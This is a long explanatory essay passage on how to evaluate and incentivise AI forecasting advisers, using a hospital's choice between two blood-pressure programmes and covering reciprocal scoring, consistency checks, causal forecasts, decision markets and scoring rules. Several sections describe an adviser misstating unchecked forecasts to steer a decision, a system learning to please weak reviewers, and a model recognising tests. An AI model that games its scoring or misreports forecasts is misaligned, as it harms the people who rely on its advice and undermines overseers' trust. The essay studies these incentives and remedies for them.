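This is good evidence that people work about as hard for a reciprocal prize as for an ordinary one, but weaker evidence about unanswerable questions. The superforecasters in the study competed for prizes based on the real outcomes, so the people predicting the superforecasters' forecasts were predicting something tied to reality. When two teams forecast something nobody will ever observe, neither team can be rewarded for matching the real outcome.

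Most of the forecasts in the second study could not be checked against outcomes. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of Covid, and how many would die if the government immediately adopted each of 11 policies or two combinations of them. The teams ranked the policies by lives saved in 2020 very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Only the forecasts of deaths without a new policy could be compared with what happened. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual figure was just under 379,000. For 2021 it was about 110,000, and almost 317,000 had already been reported by the end of September.

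The 2020 result shows that two separate teams can agree closely about policies while their shared picture of the epidemic is badly wrong. One bad year does not show that the forecasters were careless, and the 2020 figure was close to the top quarter of the range they had given. Later research supported some of their ranking, such as the low rank they gave a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. It gave less support to their favourite single policy, a three-week stay-at-home order, although the order they considered was stricter than most real ones.

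In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, Alexander calls the method exciting but adds that two teams could agree because both found the same leading paper and reported its results. He did this himself when he looked into Covid policies. It may be a sensible way to reach an answer, but the agreement then gives no evidence beyond the paper itself. He also warns that if a tournament has many weak forecasters, the strong ones will predict the weak ones' answer and everyone will converge on it.

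Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock's *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes reciprocal scoring for extinction and other long-range scenarios, and for judging how insightful an explanation is. With human teams, the method at least gives people a reason to think hard about a question when they would otherwise get no reward for it. With AI systems, it is much more doubtful that the teams are independent. Two copies of one model will match each other without any collusion, and models from different companies may also share mistakes, as Kota's AI resolvers did. A hospital group that wanted to use reciprocal scoring would do better to pair AI systems with a team of cardiologists than with other AI systems.

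### Predicting what people would conclude

Even if there is no fact about whether a stroke is twice as bad as a fall, the adviser can forecast what the hospital's patients would say after a weekend with doctors, stroke survivors and people who have had bad falls. The group need not hold a weekend meeting for every such question. It could put 100 of them to the adviser, record its forecasts, then draw five at random for a panel of patients to deliberate on. Because any of the forecasts could be checked, the adviser has a reason to forecast honestly on all 100.

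*Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), by Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues at Ought, a research organisation, and the University of Oxford, was an early attempt to train machines for this. They reasoned that careful judgments take too long to collect in large numbers, but that quick ones are easy to collect and often reach similar conclusions, so a program could learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones. More than 800 people gave about 25,000 judgments. Some were on estimates, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, which people had to answer without looking anything up. The others were on claims by American politicians, which people could research online. Each person gave a probability after 15 or 30 seconds and could revise it twice, with a limit of about four minutes for estimates and eight for political claims.

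The researchers then tried to predict the final answers. The table gives the average squared error.

| Method | Estimates | Political claims |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.137 |
| Best algorithm, trained on all the slow judgments | 0.098 | 0.123 |
| Best algorithm, trained on about 3% of the slow judgments | 0.112 | 0.127 |
| Knows the right answer and predicts that people will be certain of it | 0.216 | 0.242 |
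| Knows the right answer and predicts people's average response to it | 0.111 | 0.112 |

The algorithms did only modestly better than guessing 50%, and Evans and colleagues say their data had serious flaws. People's slow answers were too similar to their quick ones, differences between people were hard to distinguish from noise, and fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind was too few for the algorithms to learn much from the wording. Modern language models contain far more information about whales and politicians, so these results are a poor guide to what is possible now.

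In the fourth row, a predictor that knew every right answer did worse than one that always said 50%, because people who had thought for a few minutes were often unsure or mistaken. Training an AI system to predict considered judgments therefore teaches it to reproduce people's errors, and longer deliberation removes only some of them. How much this matters depends on the question. Some people think the right answer to an ethical question is whatever we would conclude after enough reflection, and for them considered judgments are the right target, but nobody thinks this about factual questions such as how much a whale weighs.

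The work contributed to a broader plan at Ought, whose *Predicting Slow Judgments* links it to distillation, a training method in which a fast system learns to predict the judgments of people who have more and more help. Rountree and Gastil (2026) argue in *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations* that scholars should use AI to simulate deliberations among citizens to support real ones. Anyone who relies on such a simulation still needs some real panels to compare it with. Those panels can test a prediction of what people would think after a weekend, but they can hardly test a prediction of what people would think after a decade.

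### Looking for contradictions

Suppose the hospital's adviser gives "fewer than 320 strokes" a 60% chance and, in a separate conversation, gives "320 strokes or more" a 50% chance. The two must add up to 100%, so the group can tell without waiting for the outcome that at least one is wrong. It can also improve them without knowing anything about strokes. If it lowers both by five points, to 55% and 45%, the sum of the two Brier scores falls by 0.005 however many strokes occur.

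Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues turned this idea into an automatic test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2025). They took 242 questions from forecasting platforms and 1,000 that a program had written from news articles, all with known answers. AI models rewrote these into sets of logically related questions, and the researchers put each question to a forecaster separately. Ten checks tested the answers against different rules. For example, the probabilities given to a question and its opposite must add up to 100%, and two wordings of the same question must get the same probability. Another check uses the rule behind the hospital's milestones, which ties an overall forecast to the conditional ones.

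To put all ten checks on one scale, the researchers imagine a trader who bets against the forecaster and calculate the profit that the trader can be sure of. For an event with probability p and its opposite with probability q, the sure profit is

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

This measure is zero when p and q add up to 100%. It is about 0.01 when they are 50% and 60%, and the researchers set that value as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the better reasoning models of the time, failed the check on opposites in 58% of cases on the platform questions and the check on rewording in 56%.

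Models with fewer contradictions also tended to forecast better. On the platform questions, the correlation between average sure profit and Brier score was 0.62 over all the checks together, and 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities. On the news questions, those correlations were 0.49 and 0.71, but the check on opposites had a correlation of −0.36, meaning that models more consistent on that check tended to forecast worse. The 0.92 was the best of many results and came from a small set of models. Some of the link exists because stronger models are better at both tasks.

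A further experiment gives reason to be cautious about the correlation between consistency and accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that corrects its own contradictions by answering related questions and adjusting its answers to the nearest consistent set. It became more consistent on the rules it corrected for, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate. A forecaster that gives 50% for every question also passes several of the checks, even though its forecasts are uninformative.

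*Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests a whole set of forecasts at once. A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that makes money whatever happens, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the forecast probabilities break the rules of probability. The researchers divided a share's next-day return into four ranges, which, with their combinations, give 14 events. For each of 100 combinations of share and date, they asked 15 models for the probability of each event, using a separate session for each event. They then computed the bets with the largest guaranteed profit.

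In one case, a model gave a 40% chance to a small fall in a share's price, 38.33% to a small rise and 81.67% to "a small fall or a small rise". If each bet pays $1, a trader can bet on the first two for a total of 78.33 cents and sell the third for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the share does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents. The researchers divide this by the three bets to get a profit of about 0.011 per unit staked.

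| | Best model | Worst model |
|---|---|---|
| Sure profit per unit staked | 0.002 | 0.199 |
| Brier score | 0.197 | 0.216 |

The profits differ about a hundredfold, while the Brier scores are close together. The sure profit clearly separated 101 of 105 pairs of models, and the Brier score only 32. The two measures ranked the models similarly, with a correlation of 0.91. The test can therefore tell models apart with far less data than an ordinary record needs, and without waiting for outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar used it for returns on single days two, five and ten years ahead. For GPT-OSS-120B, the sure profit on those days was between 0.007 and 0.008, compared with 0.002 for the next day.

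GPT-OSS-120B was also the most consistent of the 15, ahead of much stronger systems such as Claude Fable 5. On this one subject, at least, a client that chose its adviser by consistency alone would have passed over those systems.

Adding an irrelevant note to the question could raise the sure profit about tenfold. The worst note said that the person asking knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%, and even a note that their phone battery was at 70% had an effect. The contradictions almost disappeared when the researchers asked about all 14 events in one session. A hospital group should therefore ask its questions separately when testing the adviser, and together when it wants to use the answers.

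A lack of contradictions proves very little about an adviser's accuracy, even though any contradiction is proof of an error. As Andrews and Sarkar note, a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. So is an adviser that gives extinction a 0.001% chance this century and keeps its other forecasts in line with that. Andrews and Sarkar also suggest using the sure profit as a reward in training, which would probably remove the contradictions. But consistency could then stop being a sign of accuracy, since a model can learn to be consistent without learning anything about the world.

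### Testing on work that people can already judge

Some research projects are too long and conceptual to check. For these, Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote Redwood Research's essay on deferring to AI systems, suggests testing an AI system on similar work in a field where people can judge the result. One example is string theory, which physicists have already studied extensively. Developers would train a system on text without the later results, either by filtering them out or by using only text from before a certain date. They would then give it the early problems and see whether it made sensible progress.

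Filtering is difficult for the same reasons that backtests leak. Greenblatt's other source of tests, unpublished conceptual research, avoids much of this trouble. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, which study the dangers of advanced AI, both have such research. An AI system could try to reproduce or improve on the findings, which it is unlikely to have seen in training. But the judges would compare its answers with their own conclusions, so they might give a poor mark to a system that had spotted a mistake in the original work.

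To measure the effect of bad checking, he also proposes that developers improve a system using only the judgments of weak or hurried reviewers, then have much better reviewers assess the result. If the system's apparent gains shrink a lot, it has learned to please reviewers, and developers should expect the same on work that nobody can review well. If the gains hold up as the gap between the reviewers widens, there is some reason to think they will hold up a little beyond the widest gap tested.

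Greenblatt expects all this to be hard and does not think it would give high assurance. A system that does well in string theory may still make poor strategic decisions, because those depend more on its goals. It may also recognise that it is being tested. The essay assumes that developers have dealt separately with systems that would deliberately deceive them.

The hospital group can run a small version of this test. Suppose an internal inquiry in 2019 spent six months finding out why an earlier blood-pressure programme had failed, and the group never published the report. The group can give the adviser the records the inquiry started with and ask why the programme failed. If the adviser blames the clinics' opening hours, as the inquiry did, that counts somewhat in its favour, and ten such matches would count for more. If it blames the dosage instead, the group should check the dosage before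 marking the answer wrong.

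## Outcomes of the options not taken

The hospital group adopted programme A, the register listed 316 strokes, and the adviser's 60% forecast earned a good score. Nobody will learn how many strokes the same patients would have had under B. Suppose a third adviser had given the target a 60% chance under either programme and recommended B because it costs less. Its Brier score would also be 0.16, although it gave the opposite advice. If B would have led to 300 strokes, the group paid extra for the worse programme, but the adviser's good score does not reflect that.

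### Conditional and causal forecasts

The adviser's 5% for B could be a conditional forecast or a causal one. Read strictly, a conditional forecast is the probability of the event in those futures where the group chooses B. A decision-maker needs the *causal forecast*, which is the probability of the event if something unrelated to strokes, such as a coin toss, made the group choose B. Statisticians write the conditional forecast as P(Y | B) and the causal one as P(Y | do(B)).

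The chance of an outcome given a choice can differ from the choice's effect on that outcome when the choice reveals something about the world. Scott Alexander gives an example in his Astral Codex Ten essay on AI forecasters. Suppose the Democrats want to know whether Gavin Newsom or Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would be more likely to win the presidency as their candidate. An AI system might reason that socialists do well in hard times, so if the party nominates Ocasio-Cortez there is probably an economic crisis, for which voters will blame Trump. It might then give her a 90% chance of winning if nominated, and Newsom 50%. Both figures could be accurate even if Newsom would do better than her in both a crisis and a boom, in which case a party that chose by these figures would nominate the weaker candidate.

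In January 2026, Alexander gave a numerical example in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. In it, there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil before an election. Oil speeds up growth whoever wins, and it makes voters more likely to keep the Republicans in office. The Democrats' policies always produce three points more growth than the Republicans'.

| | No oil (75%) | Oil (25%) |
|---|---|---|
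| Growth if Democrats win | 5% | 10% |
| Growth if Republicans win | 2% | 7% |
| Chance that Republicans win | 50% | 90% |

There is oil in 37.5% of the futures where Republicans win, but in only about 6% of those where Democrats win. Growth therefore averages 3.9% after a Republican victory and 5.3% after a Democratic one, so the Democrats' advantage looks like 1.4 points instead of three. If oil added ten points of growth instead of five, the Republicans would have the higher average even though their policies are worse.

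A budget cut could distort the hospital group's forecasts in the same way. The group would probably choose the cheaper programme B only if its budget had shrunk, and a group with less money also employs fewer nurses. The adviser's 5% might then partly reflect the effect of having fewer nurses. The group can reduce this problem by asking, "Suppose the board tossed a coin and the coin chose B. How likely are fewer than 320 strokes?"

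### The dispute over decision markets

Economists and bloggers have argued for years about the same confusion in decision markets, where people bet on the results of a choice that hasn't been made yet. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to his 1999 article. He later called its use in government *futarchy*. A company considering dismissing its chief executive would open two markets on its future share price. The exchange would cancel all bets in one market unless the chief executive leaves, and all bets in the other unless the chief executive stays. If traders expect a higher share price after a dismissal, the board has a reason to dismiss the chief executive.

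Since at least 2015, when *Prediction Markets are Confounded* appeared, critics have objected that these prices are conditional forecasts. The blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, imagines that traders have heard a rumour that the chair of Tesla's board hates Elon Musk and wants to ruin him. If she dismisses Musk, the rumour is probably true, and she may then damage Tesla to destroy his wealth. Traders will therefore expect a low share price after a dismissal, even if they think a new chief executive would do slightly better than Musk.

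Dynomight argues that this can happen even if the market makes the decision itself. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time, while coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. After a week of betting, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price, pays $1 per bet if it lands heads, and refunds all bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice. But if traders expect to find out what coin B is before the market closes, a bet on B is worth almost $1 to them, because they collect $1 if it always lands heads, and if it always lands tails, its price collapses and they get their money back.

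Bolton Bailey, a user of the betting site Manifold, ran this market, and coin B's price soon rose to about 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Under Bailey's rules, traders learned the coin's nature a day before the close, and the closing prices were right. Dynomight then designed a version that could close at any moment, so that the bias could last until the end.

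Hanson agrees that the prices are badly biased in both versions. He says the bias arises when traders set a price, new information comes out, and the decision then depends on that information. A market avoids the bias if everyone knows the decision date, trading closes just before it, and people who know what the decision-makers know may trade. When the date is uncertain, the organiser can run a market before each possible date and include "wait" among the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson had to pick a worst-case pattern of beliefs to show prices favouring the wrong choice, and he considers the problem rare overall.

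The article about Manifold compares the flaw to gerrymandering, a problem that designers of a republic must guard against but not a reason to give up on republics. It also reports that Manifold's users let markets pick their moves in a best-of-seven match of rock-paper-scissors and won 4–3, though random moves would have won the match half the time.

Both sides accept that prices mislead when a decision uses information the traders lacked, and they disagree mainly about how often this happens. The same problem is probably common with advice from an AI system. The hospital's adviser might give its forecasts in November, before the board sees next year's budget in December and votes. To avoid this, the board should give the adviser the budget too and ask for the forecasts just before the vote.

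Alexander suggests another remedy for the oil example, a second pair of markets where people bet on what the original prices will be on the eve of the election. By then everyone will know whether there is oil, so the original prices will be 7% and 10% if there is and 2% and 5% if there isn't. Today's prices in the second pair should therefore be 3.25% for the Republicans and 6.25% for the Democrats, which gives the true gap of three points. Alexander concedes that this fails if something important happens after the eve, or if voters act on private knowledge that the prices don't yet reflect. An AI adviser can do the same calculation without a market by forecasting strokes under each programme with and without a budget cut, then weighting both programmes' figures by the same probability of a cut.

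### Grading a causal forecast

Clients can also ask an AI system for the causal figure. Alexander thinks this gives AI forecasters an advantage over markets, because an AI forecaster isn't betting against the client and has no reason to exploit the wording. After he sent FutureSearch a draft of his July 2026 essay, the company added explicitly causal forecasts to its service. He acknowledges that there is no firm way to grade such a forecast afterwards.

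Grading a causal forecast like an ordinary one would penalise the right answer. In the oil example, the correct causal forecast for growth under the Republicans is 3.25%, but growth averages 3.9% in the futures where they win. A forecaster who answered the client's question correctly would look too pessimistic, while one who gave the conditional figure would look accurate. Training a system on resolved conditional questions would therefore teach it to give conditional forecasts, even if the questions asked for causal ones.

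Dynomight proves that no payment rule can solve this if the market cancels bets on the options it doesn't choose. Two traders may agree on what will happen if the market chooses an option, but disagree about what would happen if somebody tried it after the market had rejected it. Their possible payments depend only on matters they agree about, so they will bid the same amount despite their different causal beliefs. Their bids can differ only if somebody sometimes tries the rejected option.

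### Trying B at four clinics

Suppose the hospital group has 40 clinics with 250 patients each. It draws lots, gives programme B to four of them, and gives A to the other 36. The adviser makes a forecast for each programme at every clinic, so half of its forecasts will never have an outcome. Let π be the chance that a clinic gets a certain programme, and S the score that the forecast for this programme would earn there. If the clinic gets the programme, the group records S/π. If it doesn't, the group records 0. The expected record is

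π × S/π + (1 − π) × 0 = S,

which is the score the forecast would earn if the clinic were certain to get the programme. The method is called *inverse-probability weighting*. Scores for B get a weight of 40/4 = 10, and scores for A a weight of 40/36, or about 1.11.

Say the event is that at least 80% of a clinic's patients are still collecting their drugs after six months. The adviser gives this a 90% chance under A and a 20% chance under B at every clinic. The results might look like this:

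| Programme | Clinics | Event happened | Sum of Brier scores | Weight | Weighted average over 40 clinics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 32 | 3.56 | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| B | 4 | 1 | 0.76 | 10 | 0.19 |

The four clinics got B by lot, not because they had less money or sicker patients, so these scores test causal forecasts. But B's score is very noisy. If one more of its four clinics had reached 80%, the average would have risen from 0.19 to 0.34. If one A clinic had failed instead of succeeding, A's average would have risen by only 0.02. Random error grows with the square root of the weight, so the error in B's score is about three times as large as it would be if all 40 clinics had tried B.

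Four clinics are far too few to test the forecasts about strokes. They have 1,000 patients, who would have about 35 strokes in five years if the first adviser is right about B, and 31 or 32 if the third adviser is right. Chance typically moves such a count up or down by about six. But four clinics are enough to test whether patients are more likely to stay on A. A gap between 85% and 75% after six months would be about seven times the random error, assuming the clinics are otherwise alike.

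### Why every option needs a chance

*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) proves that this weighting restores the incentive to forecast honestly for every option. The result holds for any scoring rule under which the honest report is the only best one, provided every option has some chance of being tried. The chances can be very unequal, so a decision-maker can read the forecasts, pick its favourite with a probability of 99%, and leave 1% for the others. A forecaster then expects the same score as in a separate contest for each option, so the best report for B is what it believes about B.

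They also proved that weighting cannot work if an option has no chance of being chosen. If two forecasters' beliefs differ only about that option, any report has the same expected score for both of them. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both. Chen and colleagues compare the decision-maker to an overworked teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam paper. Students will neglect the questions the assistant rarely picks, unless those questions count for more when picked.

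Random choice doesn't help if the scoring is wrong. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) studies a market where each option's chance of being chosen is proportional to its forecast chance of success. If the market gives two options 80% and 70%, a trader who believes those figures does best by changing both to 75%, so the decision-maker can no longer tell which is better. Dividing the score by the option's chance of being chosen fixes this, because the trader's expected score no longer depends on how likely each option is to be chosen.

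The drawback of drawing lots is that the decision-maker must sometimes do what it believes is wrong, and Chen and colleagues admit that a promise to do so may be "noncredible". If the hospital's adviser is right, giving B to four clinics will cause three or four extra strokes. Doctors accept this kind of harm in clinical trials when they don't know which treatment is better, but the better the adviser's record becomes, the less doubt remains to justify the draw. A government can't decide by lot whether to go to war. The board might also draw again if the lot gave B to its largest clinic. An adviser that predicted this would conclude that B had no real chance there, whatever the board had announced.

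Hanson's cheaper version is to reject at random about 5% of the changes that a market has approved, because cancelling a planned change usually costs less than making an unwanted one. A reader asked whether bets would then have to count only when the decision was random, and it seems that they would. If a market approves half of all proposals, it rejects 50% itself and random rejection stops another 2.5%, so more than 95% of rejections are not random. But if bets count only after a random rejection, the exchange cancels the bets on 39 out of 40 proposals. According to the article about Manifold, traders have little reason to correct a price when a savings account pays 4% and the exchange will probably cancel their bets. Rare random trials may suit an AI adviser better than a market, because the adviser has no money to tie up.

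### Experiments that other people run

If the group can't assign options at random, it can test the adviser on randomised trials that other people have run. Such a trial gives each option to a comparable set of people, so its result directly measures how the options' effects differ.

*Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) tested whether language models could forecast the effects found in economics studies from the plans registered before each study. The results came out after the models' cut-off dates. The models forecast 3,068 effects from 39 papers, and their forecasts were substantially more accurate than assuming no effect or assuming the average effect in other papers. With a correlation of 0.2 between effects from the same paper, the forecasts are equivalent to about 186 independent ones.

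The same paper cites Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), who used language models' answers in place of participants' to predict the effects of experiments, mostly surveys in psychology and political science. Simulated people can give realistic answers but react to a treatment differently from real people, as the title of *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) warns.

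In AI research, a team can run the same training twice with one change, so both options produce a result. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses 11,488 pairs of research ideas whose results on a shared benchmark are already known. After training, a small model, Qwen3-8B, picked the better idea 77% of the time, up from 20% before training and compared with 50% for random guessing. To guard against the possibility that a model has already seen the results, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) adds a test on 35 ideas that researchers had tried but not yet published.

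*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tests whether forecasts lead to better choices. Models predicted which changes to an AI system would help, so that an automated researcher could decide which of them to test. The study draws on records of more than 2,600 experiments in nine settings. With the same number of tests, giving a model knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the best improvement found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings raised it by 11.6%. This comes close to checking advice by its results, but a hospital group can't repeat five years of its patients' lives the way a company can repeat a training run.

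The hospital group could ask its adviser to forecast the results of registered blood-pressure trials before they come out. Thirty trials would test its causal reasoning on the right subject, even if none of them compares A with B. Two or three would show very little. *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy* describes how its author opened prediction markets on randomised self-experiments and ran two of the experiments, one on a time-management method and one on vitamin D. The 0.836 bits amount to a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and the author calls the calculation "very bad statistical practice".

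Sometimes an accident assigns options almost as randomly as a lottery would. Suppose a warehouse fire stops deliveries of programme A's drugs to five clinics, which use B for a year instead. If the delivery route decided which clinics ran out, and the route has nothing to do with how sick their patients are, comparing these five clinics with the others is almost as good as an experiment. Researchers call this a *natural experiment*. The group should get the adviser's forecast of the difference before anyone looks at the data. It should also check whether the five clinics differed from the others before the fire, since clinics on one route may all serve the same poor district.

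### Replaying a simulated world

In a simulated world, an organiser can go back and take the other option. IARPA, the agency behind the tournament that Tetlock's team won, later used simulated worlds in a programme on counterfactual forecasting. The organiser runs the simulation once, shows forecasters its history and asks them to forecast what would have happened if, say, one country had not attacked another in the tenth year. The organiser then returns the simulation to the tenth year, removes the attack and runs it again, perhaps 200 times with different random events. If peace lasts in 120 of these runs, the probability of lasting peace is about 60%, with a typical error of 3.5 percentage points.

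The organiser can then compare each forecast with this probability instead of a single outcome, which removes most of the luck from the score. A forecaster who said 60% gets a penalty of about 0, and one who said 90% gets (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. With ordinary questions, telling these two forecasters apart would take dozens of outcomes.

High scores in a simulation show that a forecaster can work out the consequences of a change under the simulator's rules, but not that it knows how the real world works. An AI system that practised on one simulator might learn only patterns specific to that simulator. The hospital group could simulate 10,000 patients under A and then under B, but the result would depend on what the builders assumed about the drugs. In a simulator built on what many doctors believed before the CAST trial, the heart-rhythm drugs would have saved lives, and an adviser that predicted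 the extra deaths would have scored badly.

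## Why rewarding accuracy favours predictable options

Nobody scores the forecast for a programme that the hospital group turns down, so an adviser can misstate that forecast without penalty. If its maker rewards it only for accuracy, the adviser also has a reason to do so.

An honest forecast of p has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is 0.24 for programme A's 60% and 0.0475 for programme B's 5%. The adviser therefore expects a penalty about a fifth as large if the group adopts B. The group will pick whichever programme the adviser rates as more likely to meet the target, so the adviser can steer it to B by reporting 4% for A and an honest 5% for B. About 35 more patients then have strokes than would have under A. The adviser's record still looks excellent, because the only forecast anyone could check was accurate.

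The bias is towards certainty, good or bad, so the wording of the question can reverse it. If chance is the only source of uncertainty, moving the target from 320 strokes to 350 has this effect:

| Target | Chance under A | Expected Brier score | Chance under B | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 320 strokes | 60% | 0.24 | 5% | 0.05 |
| Fewer than 350 strokes | 97% | 0.03 | 49% | 0.25 |

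An adviser that aimed only to maximise its score would recommend B on the first wording and A on the second, even though the programmes and the patients were the same.

### Othman and Sandholm's theorem

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm described the problem formally in 2010. Hudson (2025) retells their example in *Joint Scoring Rules*. One option succeeds 50% of the time and the other 25%, and the decision-maker takes whichever has the higher forecast. The adviser is scored by the logarithmic rule, where scores closer to zero are better. If it reports both figures honestly, the decision-maker takes the first option and the adviser's expected score is −0.69. If it reports 20% for the first option instead, the decision-maker takes the second, and the adviser's expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.56.

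They proved that no symmetric scoring rule avoids this when the decision-maker simply takes the best-looking option. A rule is *symmetric* if swapping the labels of the outcomes or the options doesn't change the scores, as with the Brier and logarithmic rules. To see why symmetry causes trouble, suppose an event's chance is either 25% or 75%, with even odds on which. A forecaster who finds out which it is could still say 50%, but under a strictly proper rule will score better on average by giving the true figure. That forecaster therefore also scores better on average than one who can only say 50%. By symmetry, an honest 25% has the same expected score as an honest 75%, so both must have a higher expected score than an honest 50%. An adviser therefore gains by steering the decision-maker from the 50% option to the 25% one.

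Decision-makers can remove the incentive by giving every option some chance of being tried, as the hospital group did when it drew lots among its clinics. Those who will always take the option that looks best need another way to remove it.

### Paying the adviser in shares

In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer give up symmetry and reward the adviser for good results. Their decision-maker asks one adviser for a recommendation and a forecast of what will happen if she follows it. She then always follows the recommendation.

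An ordinary scoring rule can favour a bad option over the best one because the bad option's outcome is easier to predict. Suppose the best option could lead to any of ten equally likely outcomes, and another option is certain to lead to a bad one. On a version of the Brier score where higher is better and 1 is perfect, an honest forecast earns 0.1 on average for the best option and 1 for the bad one.

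Their main result is that a payment can strictly reward an honest recommendation and an honest estimate of its expected value to the decision-maker, but not an honest report of anything else about the outcome. If the payment also rewarded accurate forecasts of, say, how much the results might vary, the expert would earn more from options whose variation was easy to predict, and would recommend one of these over a slightly better option.

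For a single yes-or-no target, this loses no information, because the expected value is the probability. It loses information when the group cares about several outcomes. For the group that counts a stroke as twice as bad as a fall, suppose the adviser expects 315 strokes and 520 falls under A, or 1,150 points of harm, and 350 strokes and 460 falls under B, or 1,160 points. The group can reward the adviser for recommending A and for honestly reporting 1,150. But it can't give the adviser an incentive to report the right mixture of strokes and falls, because 300 strokes and 550 falls also come to 1,150 and must earn the same expected reward.

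Oesterheld and Conitzer show that every payment scheme that works amounts to giving or selling the adviser shares in the decision-maker's project. Suppose each share pays $1,000 if the register lists fewer than 320 strokes. The first share costs $10, and each further share costs $10 more than the last. An adviser that gives A a 60% chance of this values a share at $600, so it buys 60 of them. They cost $18,300 and pay $36,000 on average, for an expected profit of $17,700. Under B a share is worth $50, so the adviser buys five and expects a profit of $100. It expects more profit under A, so it recommends A, and the group can infer the 60% from the number of shares it bought. For an AI system, the "money" could be the reward in training.

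The group has to decide which outcomes a share pays for. Shares in the stroke target don't reward the adviser for preventing falls, heart attacks or tiredness, so it may recommend a programme that is slightly better on strokes and much worse on everything else. Hudson adds that the scheme can fail if the outcome changes what the decision-maker values or can report. An adviser with 60 shares in a low stroke count also gains if doctors record borderline cases as something milder.

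The scheme is more awkward with several advisers. None of them may profit from failure, so the hospital's rival adviser couldn't bet against programme A as a trader in an ordinary prediction market could. The group also can't pay advisers in proportion to how much they change its mind. If it wants to pay more for useful information, Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest basing the reward on what the information would be worth before anyone hears it.

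Shares also don't correct for an adviser's own stake in the decision, for example when its maker has a contract with the supplier of B. Boutilier (2012), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, considers a similar case, in which the head of a company division forecasts demand for a product that the division would like to develop. The remedy is to take an ordinary proper scoring rule and subtract whatever the expert gains from the decision that the forecast leads to. The company has to know the size of the stake, although Boutilier shows that a small error about it does limited damage. This subtraction can't cancel the stake that accuracy scoring itself creates. In Boutilier's model the decision has no effect on demand, whereas the hospital group would have to know the true chances under A and B to work out what to subtract.

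### Scoring two advisers against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric scoring rule and adds a second adviser. Each adviser's score is its own ordinary score for the chosen option, minus the average score of the others:

Sᵢ = s(pᵢ) − (sum of s(pⱼ) over the other advisers) / (n − 1)

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule where higher scores are better, pᵢ is adviser i's forecast for the option the decision-maker chose, and n is the number of advisers. The scores always add up to zero.

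The expected Brier penalty for reporting q when the true chance is p, which is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², shows why this works. The first part creates the bias, because it depends on which option the group picks. Two advisers forecasting the same option both pay it, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains for the first adviser is

(q₂ − p)² − (q₁ − p)²,

which depends only on which of the two is closer to the truth.

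The group also needs a rule for when the advisers disagree. Hudson's main version takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each option, then picks the option that has the best forecast. The table shows what happens if both advisers know the true chances are 60% and 5%, and report honestly except where noted.

| Reports | Group adopts | First adviser's expected score | Who could do better |
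|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | A | 0 | Nobody |
| First says 4% for A | A, because the second says 60% | −0.31 | First, by being honest |
| Both say 4% for A | B | 0 | Either, by saying 60% for A (+0.31) |
| First says 70% for B | B | −0.42 | First, by being honest |
| Both say 70% for B | B | 0 | Either, by saying 5% for B (+0.42) |

Hudson's proof has the same structure. If any adviser makes a worse option look best, at least one adviser can win by telling the truth about it without changing the choice. If everyone makes the best option look worse than it is, any of them can win by telling the truth and getting that option chosen. The only stable situations are those where the group takes the best option and every adviser forecasts it honestly. Hudson also proves that no other kind of symmetric rule achieves this, and concludes that developers are unlikely to create such incentives by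 accident.

The guarantee covers only the chosen option. In the hospital's case, an adviser could give B any figure between 0% and 60% under the Brier version, and the other adviser would gain nothing by exposing it. The group would learn that A is better, but not by how much. It can get honest figures for more options by choosing at random among a few it would be willing to adopt.

Vague options bring back some of the bias. Hudson's example is a diner who asks for forecasts about nearby restaurants without saying which dish they would order. A forecaster could put them off a dish by predicting that they won't enjoy it. "Programme A" similarly doesn't specify doses or clinic schedules. The remedy is to describe the options in detail and repeatedly halve the set, asking at each step which half contains the better final choice. Searching a thousand versions of the two programmes would take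 about ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight options, eight possible outcomes and eight numbers describing the situation. A neural network with random settings determined the true probabilities, and a simulated decision-maker with random preferences mostly chose the options that looked best. Hudson then trained forecasting models with a reward that included the effect of their forecasts on the choice.

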